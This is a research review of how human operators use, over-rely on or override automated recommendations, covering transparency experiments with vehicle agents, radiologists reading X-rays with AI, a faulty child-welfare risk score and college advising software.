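A critiquing system lets the operator do the work and comments when something looks wrong. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) tested one with blood bank technologists in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*. Before a transfusion, a technologist must work out which antibodies are in the patient's blood, mostly by ruling out candidates from a panel of test results. The software displayed the results, let the technologist mark conclusions on the screen, and interrupted with an explanation if a step appeared to be a mistake. Technologists who received these critiques made far fewer errors than those who used the same software without them, and did better on a case the computer's knowledge did not fully cover.

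That last result is the main reason to use critiquing. If a computer proposes a complete answer to a case outside its competence, the user may never work through the case. With critiquing, the user has already worked through it and can compare the computer's criticism with their own reasoning.

A critic creates a different risk, however, because its user may take silence as approval. The officers of the Royal Majesty similarly relied on an alarm's silence. A critic also needs the user to produce something it can check. A technologist produces a series of marks, and a pilot replanning a route produces a sketch, but an officer watching an autopilot may do nothing for hours. Critiquing therefore suits diagnosis and planning better than continuous monitoring, unless the designer gives the operator something to produce, such as an hourly position estimate.

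Judgement-first designs are simpler because the automation does not have to infer the operator's reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested one such design and two other ways to slow people down. The 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The first design showed the AI's suggestion only after participants had made a choice, which they could then change. The second made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Participants in the three designs combined followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

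The participants did not much like being slowed down, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though designers presumably most want to reach the second group. A supervisor who dislikes a display may work around it, for example by entering a careless first judgement to make the advice appear.

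Committing to an answer first may also make people too reluctant to change it. This could partly explain why people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed rejected so much good advice, but we can't tell how much choosing first contributed because there was no comparison group that saw the advice immediately. A designer who measures only how often people follow wrong advice would miss this reluctance.

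### Staying silent where the person knows better

Designers can decide case by case whether to remove or delay the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, particularly when its prediction is least certain. They reason that a recommendation can change the consequences of a mistake as well as inform the decision. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, and turns out to be wrong, may be in more trouble than a judge who made the same mistake while following its advice.

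If jailing a harmless defendant and releasing one who later offends are equally bad, a judge should release anyone whose chance of offending is below 50 per cent. But if a wrongful release feels twice as bad when the algorithm advised against it, the judge will release only those with a chance below one in three. A judge who puts the chance at 40 per cent will then follow the advice to jail while believing release is the better decision. This judge has weighed the evidence correctly, so a display that explains the evidence better will not help.

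Withholding the recommendation removes the extra penalty but also removes information. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1. The risky option is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more, and good otherwise. Suppose the algorithm either recommends the safe option when its number is above one half and the risky option when it is below, or returns "don't know" when its number is in the middle third and makes a recommendation only outside it. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the person works out the odds correctly, the error rates are as follows.

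| | Always recommends | Can say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against the advice feel no worse | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mistakes against the advice feel twice as bad | 13.9% | 9.0% |

Most of the improvement occurs even without pressure on the person, because a "don't know" shows that the algorithm's number is somewhere in the middle. Adding it reduces error by 4.2 percentage points for a person who feels no pressure and by 4.9 for one who does. In this example, withholding recommendations helps only because it is selective, since a person who never receives one is wrong 25 per cent of the time.

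The argument also assumes that the person understands what a missing recommendation means. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested how well people use this information in an online experiment with 1,083 participants. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Whether an applicant was good depended on both. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. Participants could see a chart of the whole pool and an explanation of the algorithm's rule, but got no feedback on their decisions.

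The algorithm that would do best by itself recommended hiring every type except A. But the participants already knew to hire the engineers, so advice about engineers was useless to them. Another version therefore left engineers out of its calculation, and as a result it also recommended against hiring type E. Two further versions matched these two except that they gave no recommendation for types B and C. The table gives the share of hiring decisions that were correct.

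| How the algorithm works out its advice | Advice on every type | Silent on types B and C |
|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| From sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 80.1% |

Participants with no algorithm were right 69.5 per cent of the time. An algorithm alone could be right at most 76 per cent of the time, as could a person with only the applicant's role.

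Withholding some recommendations improved decisions when the algorithm took no account of what participants knew. When the algorithm already allowed for their knowledge, withholding recommendations made performance slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. With the version that both ignored engineers and gave no recommendation on B and C, someone who used the information perfectly would have made only one mistake in 25, and participants fell far short of that. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this to participants deciding inconsistently without a recommendation and to the difficulty of using more complicated advice.

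The most successful version always gave a recommendation, yet participants overrode it in 25.6 per cent of cases, compared with 19.7 per cent for the standard version. Many of these overrides were correct decisions to hire engineers. A designer who knows what the operator knows may therefore do better to aim the advice at cases that knowledge doesn't cover than to remove the advice. The researchers could do this easily because they had made up the applicants and knew what information the participants and the system each had. On a ship or in a control room, the designer may not know in advance what the operator will notice.

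### The vehicle task without a recommendation

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) showed people the automation's analysis both with and without its recommendation, which the earlier experiments with uninhabited vehicles had not done. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Of these students, 46 saw no analysis, 48 saw the automation's final scores for each vehicle, and 48 saw both the scores and how the automation had calculated them. The recommendation was right on 82.5 per cent of missions.

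After choosing a vehicle, the students who saw an analysis also had to say whether the analysis was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues expected them to examine it more closely, and so benefit more from it, when they had no recommendation to rely on.

| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Judged correctly whether the analysis was accurate | 93% | 94% |
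| Average time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 61.5 | 58.5 |

Without a recommendation, the students were slightly better at detecting faulty information. The difference was statistically significant but only one percentage point, which is less than one mission in 60. Workload ratings suggest that they also examined the analysis more closely. Without recommendations, students who had the analysis rated their workload higher than students who didn't, but with recommendations the ratings did not differ significantly.

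The experiment may understate how much a recommendation discourages checking. The students had to judge the analysis after every mission and were then told whether they were right, so they had a reason to examine it in both conditions. Few operators get such a prompt and feedback on every decision. Removing the recommendation also left most of the advice in place, because students could often see from the scores which vehicle the automation favoured.

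Closer scrutiny did not lead to better choices. With a recommendation, students who saw the analysis chose the right vehicle on 91 per cent of missions, significantly more often than those who did not see it. Without a recommendation, students who saw the analysis were right on 86 per cent of missions, not significantly more often than those who did not. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the analysis helped only when a recommendation came with it. However, they base this on two separate comparisons, and the direct test found no significant difference in benefit between the two conditions, so the analysis may have helped a little in both. The results do not support the original prediction that the analysis would help more without a recommendation.

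Seeing the analysis helped students distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, and it also made them more inclined to agree, as in the group's earlier experiments. The overall accuracy of 89 per cent does not show how often they rejected wrong advice, but the earlier experiments allow a rough estimate. In those, people with the most detailed displays accepted 91 to 94 per cent of right recommendations. If the students accepted 93 per cent, they must have rejected about 70 per cent of the wrong ones to reach 89 per cent overall.

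Without recommendations, the same students were right on 85 per cent of missions. If they were also right on 85 per cent of the missions where the automation was wrong, then removing the recommendations would have prevented about 2.6 errors caused by bad advice per 100 missions, but added about 6.6 that the recommendations had prevented. Removal would be worthwhile only if errors did over about 2.5 times more harm on the missions where the automation was wrong than on the others.

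In the icing simulation, by contrast, accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points but wrong information raised it by 59, so pilots were worse off even with an aid that was right more than twice as often as it was wrong.

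## Supervisory tasks in which the operator knows something the automation does not

The Recommender in the vehicle experiments sometimes left out a hazard that participants could see on the map, but it also made arithmetic errors, and the rejection rates combine both kinds of error. Researchers linked to the US Army Research Laboratory have come closer to testing the effect of information that only the operator has. They sent participants messages that the automation did not use, and recorded whether participants overruled the automation when those messages showed it was wrong.

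### An agent without the commander's messages

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uninhabited vehicles. Before each mission, they received four messages, such as patrol reports, vehicle updates and notes from the commander, but only two were relevant. A planning program, the "agent", then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. In three of the eight missions in each block, Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

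Every participant used three displays. The first showed only the plan, and the second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles it had chosen. The third also listed uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. The acceptance and rejection rates in the table come from Bhaskara's review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (2017). The rates in the first row equal those in the second row minus the gains the review reports. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

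| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | d′ | Missions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | 86% |

Giving operators information that the automation lacked did not by itself ensure that they rejected wrong plans. With the plainest display, participants accepted 45 per cent of the wrong plans, although they had received the information that showed these plans were wrong. Overall, they did only slightly better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every plan.

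The fuller displays raised the rejection of wrong advice by 26 percentage points, whereas the Australian experiments found almost no change. The quality of the displayed reasons may explain the difference. When the Recommender was wrong, its displayed reasons contained the same mistake. Bhaskara notes that the reasons Mercado's agent displayed were always accurate, and that the agent was wrong only because of something they did not cover. For example, an operator who knew that the commander wanted a quiet approach could see that the agent had picked its plan for speed.

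The reason listing uncertainties helped is less obvious. The agent could list its uncertainty about how fog would affect a vehicle, but not a message it had never received. Perhaps seeing any uncertainty reminded participants to go back to their own messages. If so, a display can help operators use information that only they have, even if it doesn't identify what the automation is missing.

In a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave participants a similar agent for defending a base. All three versions of the display showed the agent's reasons. The second added the projected success of each plan, and the third added the agent's uncertainty and its assumptions. For example, the third version could show that the agent did not know how long a search would take and had assumed a quick one. Participants accepted more right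 plans and rejected more wrong ones with the third version than with the first. They also took longer to decide, whereas response times in the 2016 experiment had not increased.

Participants in the follow-up found the third version the least usable. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports on two experiments with displays of this type. Trust in the agent rose as the display showed more, but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. The lack of a further rise matters little when the agent is wrong in three missions out of eight. A designer who chose between these displays by asking operators which one they liked or trusted most could easily pick the wrong one.

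Participants would probably have made more correct decisions if the agent had received the messages. Missing information caused all of the agent's errors in the 2016 experiment, so with the messages it would have been right every time. If participants had still rejected 11 per cent of right plans, as they did with the fullest display, they would have been correct on 89 per cent of missions instead of 86. The same calculation for the plan-only display gives 76 per cent instead of 68. Both estimates are probably too low, since people would presumably reject fewer plans from an agent that was never wrong.

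But the experiment could not have shown a benefit from withholding information. Withholding is supposed to keep operators alert to failures nobody foresaw, as in the 1,000 missions, and this agent had no such failures.

### Rerouting a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe two experiments that differed in how much operators knew about their surroundings. In each, 60 participants, mostly young adults, supervised a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated town. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog, heavy traffic or a roadside bomb, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route.

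Messages from a commander stated whether the hazard was real or had cleared. The agent apparently did not use these messages, so it sometimes suggested a detour that the convoy no longer needed. It was right four times out of six in each mission. Over three missions, this gave every participant 12 right suggestions and six wrong ones. Participants also had to answer questions from command and watch the vehicles' cameras for threats. (Wright and colleagues left out five people who fell asleep during their sessions. That is reasonable, but it does remove the least watchful supervisors.)

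In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second, it showed hazards on the detour as well. Each experiment had three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the agent's reason for it, and the third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received its information. The table gives averages per person.

| Hazards shown on | Display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
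|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Original route | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Original route | With reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Both routes | With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Both routes | With reason and its age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, showing participants the reason led them to accept about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group that did not see the reason.

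Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues think that the age made the situation ambiguous and that participants responded by deferring to the agent. Alternatively, "one hour ago" may have sounded recent and made the agent's report seem more reliable than the commander's message. Participants who saw the age also trusted the agent most, averaging 61.6 out of 84 on a questionnaire. Those who saw only the reason trusted it least, at 54.4, and made the best decisions.

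Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, but in the first experiment some of it may have been caution. They had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so wrongly accepting it meant only an unnecessary detour, while wrongly rejecting it meant driving towards the fog or the bomb. The score counted both mistakes equally, but a participant who was unsure whether the hazard had cleared had good reason to take the detour.

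In the second experiment, the display made no significant difference to the number of wrong suggestions accepted or to the total score. Participants accepted few wrong suggestions with any display, but they rejected about 30 per cent of the right ones.

### Comparing the two convoy experiments

Operators in the second experiment, who knew more about the surroundings, accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, so the extra knowledge may not have cured their complacency. The groups that saw only the suggestion are the best comparison, because the agent told them the same thing in both experiments. In those groups, the number of wrong suggestions accepted fell from 3.25 to 1.00, and the number of right suggestions rejected rose from 0.85 to 3.75. Judging by the published standard errors, both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Total scores were slightly lower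 in the second experiment, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Averaged over the three displays, participants overrode the agent about 4.6 times out of 18 in the first experiment and 8.4 times in the second. Only about 1.2 of the 3.9 extra overrides were correct. Calculated from the average rates, d′ was roughly 1.7 in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second. Participants with the fuller map were more willing to reject both right and wrong suggestions, but there is no sign in these figures that they were better at telling them apart. The d′ figures are rough because they ignore differences between participants.

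That may have been a sensible response to the new task. Because the detour could now have its own hazards, accepting it was no longer the safe choice when participants were in doubt. They may therefore have changed their behaviour because the consequences of mistakes had changed, as well as what they knew.

Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce the harm done by ambiguous reasoning from the agent. Their results support this for one kind of error, accepting wrong suggestions. Among participants who saw the age of the information, these errors fell from 2.65 to 1.50 with the fuller map. But rejections of right suggestions rose from 0.75 to 3.10, and the total score fell from 14.7 to 13.4.

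Showing the reason seems to have helped more in the first experiment than in the second. It prevented 2.1 wrong acceptances in the first and 0.1 in the second, a gap of about three standard errors. This comparison is needed because a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that the effects differ. However, participants in the second experiment accepted only one wrong suggestion on average even without a reason, so there was little left to improve.

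The researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. They recruited both sets of participants from the same university pool, which makes large differences between them unlikely but does not rule them out. They also changed two things at once for the groups that saw reasons, giving them the fuller map and much longer messages explaining how the agent had weighed each hazard.

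The agent also used the extra hazards on the map, so they were not information that only the operator had. The two experiments therefore compare operators who know more with operators who know less, without testing the effect of withholding information from the automation.

### Knowing, noticing and weighing

The case for withholding information first assumes that the operator knows something relevant that the automation lacks. All of these experiments were designed to meet this condition, at least in that the messages appeared on the operator's screen. But an operator can know a fact without knowing that the automation lacks it. A participant who read that the fog had lifted may have assumed that the agent had this information too and was suggesting the detour for some other reason. In that case, the message would have been a much weaker reason to override.

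The convoy display that showed the age of the agent's information comes closest to testing this. If the agent's report is six hours old and the commander's message has just arrived, the agent probably does not know what the message says. Yet in the first experiment, participants who could see the age accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw only the reason. Operators may need a plainer statement of what the agent does not know, such as "RoboLeader does not receive messages from command".

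The convoy experiments were a harder test than Mercado's of the second premise, that the operator notices when the information matters. Each convoy mission had 12 updates from the commander, only two of which called for an override. They arrived among questions and messages meant for other units, at a rate of about one every 30 seconds. In the second experiment, people with less working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, perhaps because some of them had forgotten the relevant update. But working memory explained only about 8 per cent of the variation, and the first experiment found no such link.

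As in the life-support plant, researchers cannot tell from the decisions alone whether people failed to notice the information or noticed it but failed to weigh it. They could again question people immediately after each decision, this time about what the message contained and whether the agent had taken it into account.

Mercado's experiment was probably an easy test of the third premise, that the operator weighs the information correctly. If the commander wants something that Plan A does not provide, Plan A is wrong, and the operator has nothing to weigh. The first convoy experiment was similar, since a message that the hazard had cleared was conclusive. The lights reported on the Royal Majesty were much harder to use, because they did not prove that the GPS was wrong.

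Participants in the second convoy experiment had more to weigh, because they had to compare hazards on two routes. When they saw only the suggestion, they took about 11 seconds to decide, compared with less than eight in the first experiment, and they still rejected many correct suggestions. These results give reason to doubt that people who weigh one decisive message well would do equally well with several uncertain ones.

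### Less reliable automation gets more scrutiny

Suppose a designer stops sending the commander's messages to an agent, and operators begin to reject more of its wrong advice. They may do so because they now have information the agent lacks and can use it to judge the advice. The agent is also wrong more often than before, which could by itself make them more watchful. That second explanation would fit the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, in which people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied, and the 2023 vehicle experiment, in which they rejected somewhat more wrong advice from a less reliable Recommender.

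Lower reliability could greatly increase correct rejections even if operators got no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If d′ is 1.5 and wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, an ideal operator should reject about 11 per cent of the wrong recommendations from an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time. For an agent that is right 62.5 per cent of the time, as Mercado's was, the figure rises to about 66 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at the correct rejection rate would see a sixfold improvement and might credit it to operator-only information.

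Measuring d′ only partly solves the problem, because operators who distrust an agent may check its advice more carefully, which can also improve discrimination. A rise in d′ could therefore come from the private information or from the extra checking that an unreliable agent prompts.

Withholding information from the automation also introduces new errors. The operator already has the correct answer in these cases, so the new errors may be easier to detect than the existing failures. The average correct rejection rate could then rise even if operators were no better at catching the existing failures.

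### A direct test

Mercado's experiment and the convoy experiments are indirect evidence about withholding information from the automation, because none had a group whose agent received the missing messages. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of reliability, an experimenter would need at least three groups doing the same task. In the first, both the operator and the automation would have the information. In the second, only the operator would have it. In the third, both would have it, but the experimenter would add other errors until the automation was as unreliable as in the second.

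The table shows how this might work with 100 missions per person, 20 of which depend on a message from the commander.

| Who has the messages | Errors from missing messages | Added errors | Unforeseen failures | Automation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and automation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Operator only | 20 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| Operator and automation, reliability lowered | 0 | 20 | 5 | 75% |

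The five unforeseen failures would be identical in all three groups, and the commander's messages would not help operators detect them. One such failure could be a faulty position sensor that the operator could check against a camera. If operators with private messages caught more of these failures than the first group, but no more than the third, the benefit would come from the automation's unreliability. If they also caught more than the third group, having information of their own would seem to make them better supervisors in general.

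The experimenter should also calculate d′ over all 100 recommendations. This comparison is fair only if the 20 added errors are about as easy to detect as the errors from missing messages. A pilot study could check this by asking people to solve the same missions without an agent.

Testing the fourth premise, that withholding information from the automation gives a better result than sharing it, requires comparing the total harm from mistakes in the first two groups. The comparison must include correct recommendations that operators reject, because the second convoy experiment suggests that these rejections can outnumber the errors operators prevent.

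It would also be worth dividing the operator-only group in two and telling only half of them that the automation does not receive the messages. If the informed half did much better, the problem would be that operators do not know what the automation lacks. Telling them takes little effort, and a designer could do it wherever the automation lacks information by accident.

Such an experiment would need more people than the ones so far. Suppose operators in one group catch 20 per cent of the unforeseen failures and those in another catch 30 per cent. With five failures per person, an experimenter would need about 60 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if some people caught nearly all the failures and others almost none. The convoy experiments had 20 people per group. Five failures in 100 missions is far more than most real operators see, but with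 one failure per person, each group would need about 300 people.

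## Private information in medicine, welfare, advising and business

Researchers in medicine, public services and business have also studied people who have information that an algorithm lacks. Some of these studies included many more people than the convoy experiments and observed them at their real jobs. Most of these people judge one case at a time rather than supervise a running process. The algorithm often gives them a probability or a score, so it isn't always clear what counts as an override.

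### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI model's predictions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

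The AI used only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this. By design, only they had the patient's history. A cloudy patch on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, and without one, cancer becomes more likely.

Radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the standard. The radiologists' average error, measured as the gap between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1), was about 0.22.

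The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the history reduced that error by 4 per cent. The five specialists had the history too, so some of that reduction may just be agreement between people who had read the same notes.

The AI did not help radiologists significantly more when they also had the patient's history. It should have, if having their own information made people better at judging when to trust the AI, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the history had only a small effect to begin with. The experiment also didn't include an AI that had the history, so it can't show whether radiologists should withhold it from the AI. Hospitals would find it hard to supply training data for such an AI, because privacy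 law requires someone to review the written notes by hand.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In Agarwal and colleagues' best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, whereas an ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so the radiologists treated AI evidence that favoured disease by ten to one as if it favoured disease by only 1.8 to one, and their own ten-to-one evidence as if it were about 7.6 to one.

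Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why its predictions failed to help. A radiologist who made only this mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, and would still benefit. The radiologists' second mistake was to apply the odds rule as if the AI's prediction were independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

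Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 per cent, and then the AI reports 20 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence of disease because it is above the 10 per cent base rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's figure would rise to about 46 per cent. But the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account. If the AI normally reports much more than 20 per cent when a shadow like this one is a sign of disease, its low figure is a reason for the radiologist to go below 40 per cent.

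The researchers sorted the assessments by what this second mistake would do to them. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI | Change with ideal use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
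| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes add up to almost exactly zero, while the ideal changes add up to a reduction of about 0.077, roughly a third of the average error. By these estimates, the radiologists lost far more by misusing the AI than they gained from the history.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the same problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the benefit of an AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows, so an accurate AI may add little if it relies on the evidence the person has.

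The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For one of the abnormalities, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. However high that cost is, radiologists should decide only about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This resembles selectively withholding recommendations, except that the AI also decides many cases alone.

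The calculation assumes that radiologists would read these cases just as they did in the experiment. But they might behave differently if they knew that the AI passes on only the cases that are difficult for it, because the referral itself would give them information about the case. The AI model also dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably handle more of the cases.

Results varied widely among the radiologists, and about 48 per cent did improve with the AI. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who will benefit, but people with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gain more. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is probably not the main explanation.

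### Faulty risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people doing their ordinary work with an algorithm that had accidentally gone wrong, whereas the radiologists knew they were in an experiment.

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of items of administrative data to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The workers also know what the caller said, which the tool does not use, and can look up the records directly. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or above, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

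The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong data. For example, database queries were returning zeros instead of the correct values. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared how workers had acted when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

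Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault. They might have done better than the tool because the call revealed something that no database contained and that the tool was never meant to have. They might also have seen an entry in the records that the tool had accidentally counted as zero.

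Workers could have produced this result without noticing that anything was wrong with the score. A worker who never looked at it might, going by the call alone, investigate 70 per cent of the families whose correct score is high and 40 per cent of the others. This worker would appear to override 30 per cent of the high scores displayed correctly and 60 per cent of those displayed by mistake. The difference would come entirely from the information in the call, even though it would look like an ability to spot bad scores.

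The real workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they did not ignore it. Still, some of their apparent skill could have arisen in this way. A decision based on good independent evidence helps families just as much whether or not the worker doubts the score, but the difference matters to a designer who hopes the same workers would catch a fault that their other information doesn't reveal.

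De-Arteaga and colleagues also judge workers against the corrected score, which is only a prediction, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong about the child. A low-risk case may also deserve an investigation for reasons the tool isn't designed to measure, so a worker may override the score without distrusting it.

### When the extra information does harm

People do not always use what they know impartially. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained clerical or other human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they tended to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A judge who does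 this may well believe they know something about the defendant that the score leaves out.

Xu shows that even accurate information can make decisions worse if the person applies a different standard from the organisation. Suppose a call worker investigates only when the risk is above 70 per cent, the county's threshold is 50 per cent, and the algorithm puts a case at 75 per cent. A worker who has no other information will investigate, and will be wrong a quarter of the time.

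The worker may also have private information that moves the estimated risk to either 65 or 85 per cent, with equal probability. At 85 per cent the worker investigates and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, while at 65 per cent the worker closes the case and is wrong 65 per cent of the time. The average error rate therefore rises from 25 to 40 per cent, although the worker knows more and has reasoned correctly. The county would do better to act directly on the algorithm's figure.

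### College advisers and the missing risk scores

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who met students regularly and had access to software that used administrative data to flag those at risk of doing badly. The advisers also knew what students told them, for example that a health condition made it hard to walk between distant classrooms, or that a student was enrolled only to please a parent.

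The researchers did not have the risk scores, so they could not measure how often the advisers departed from the algorithm. As an indirect test, they checked whether an adviser's actions contained information about a student's future that the administrative data did not. They paired students with nearly identical data and randomly swapped the recorded actions within pairs, many times over. If the advisers had relied only on the data, the swapped records should match the students' later results about as well as the real ones. If the real records match better, the actions must either reflect other information or have affected the results themselves.

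Five of the 20 types of action passed the test, including correcting a student's schedule and warning about progress towards a degree. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, so an estimated two thirds of the advisers' interventions were potentially targeted using information the algorithm lacked.

The estimate may overstate how often advisers used private information, because it counts every action of a type that passed the test, and many of those actions may have been routine. For instance, advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default. The researchers also matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled. Two students with the same school grades might have done very differently in their first year at college. An adviser who warned only the one who had failed mathematics would pass the test, even though an up-to-date algorithm would also have that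 information.

The advisers' notes are better evidence that they used private information at least sometimes. But the most common reason they gave for asking a student to make an appointment was low engagement, such as missing the last appointment, which the university could fairly easily record and feed to the software. The case for leaving information with a person is stronger when it comes out only in conversation, as with the student who was at college because of family pressure.

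Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. It is much more likely that advisers were helping students who were already in trouble than that they were harming students. Schechtman and colleagues prove that quantitative records of this kind cannot settle such questions, because the data can be identical whether or not advisers target their help expertly.

### Why outcomes in the field are hard to read

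To tell whether overrides improved outcomes, we need to know how the overridden cases turned out, but the override often determines whether anyone finds out. If a call worker rejects a high score and closes the case, nobody visits the family, so a mistake goes unnoticed unless another report comes in. If the worker rejects a low score and orders an investigation, the county learns a good deal about the result. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues relied on a panel of specialists for the same reason, since hospitals order follow-up tests mostly for patients whose radiologist has already seen something suspicious.

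According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the hotline introduced the tool, a larger share of investigated cases led to services for the family. The summary concludes that workers and the tool did better together than either would alone. However, this measure covers only investigated cases, so it can be misleading.

A rise in the share of investigated families who receive services does not show that more families are getting help. In an invented example, a hotline investigates 100 cases and 50 of the families receive services. It then becomes more selective and investigates 60 cases, and 40 of those families receive services. The share rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but ten families who would have had help now get none. A before-and-after comparison also has no period in which the tool decided by itself, so it cannot show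 that people with the tool do better than full automation. Other things at the county may also have changed at the same time.

A second kind of selection occurs because people choose which cases to act on. Advisers send warnings to students who are struggling, so students who receive warnings do worse on average even if every warning helps. Selection can also make advice look more helpful than it is. Students often asked their advisers for help with next term's schedule, and those who ask are probably already planning to return. Recommending a schedule therefore predicts that a student will return, regardless of what the adviser recommends.

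Random assignment removes both problems, but only for what researchers assign. Georgia State randomly gave 520 students the intensive advising programme and 517 ordinary advising. After four years the first group's grades were significantly higher, by 0.16 points on average, and after six years its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. The trial is good evidence for the whole package, which included the software, specially trained advisers and about 150 students per adviser, compared with 300 elsewhere at the university. It does not show how much of the benefit came from advisers knowing things the software did not.

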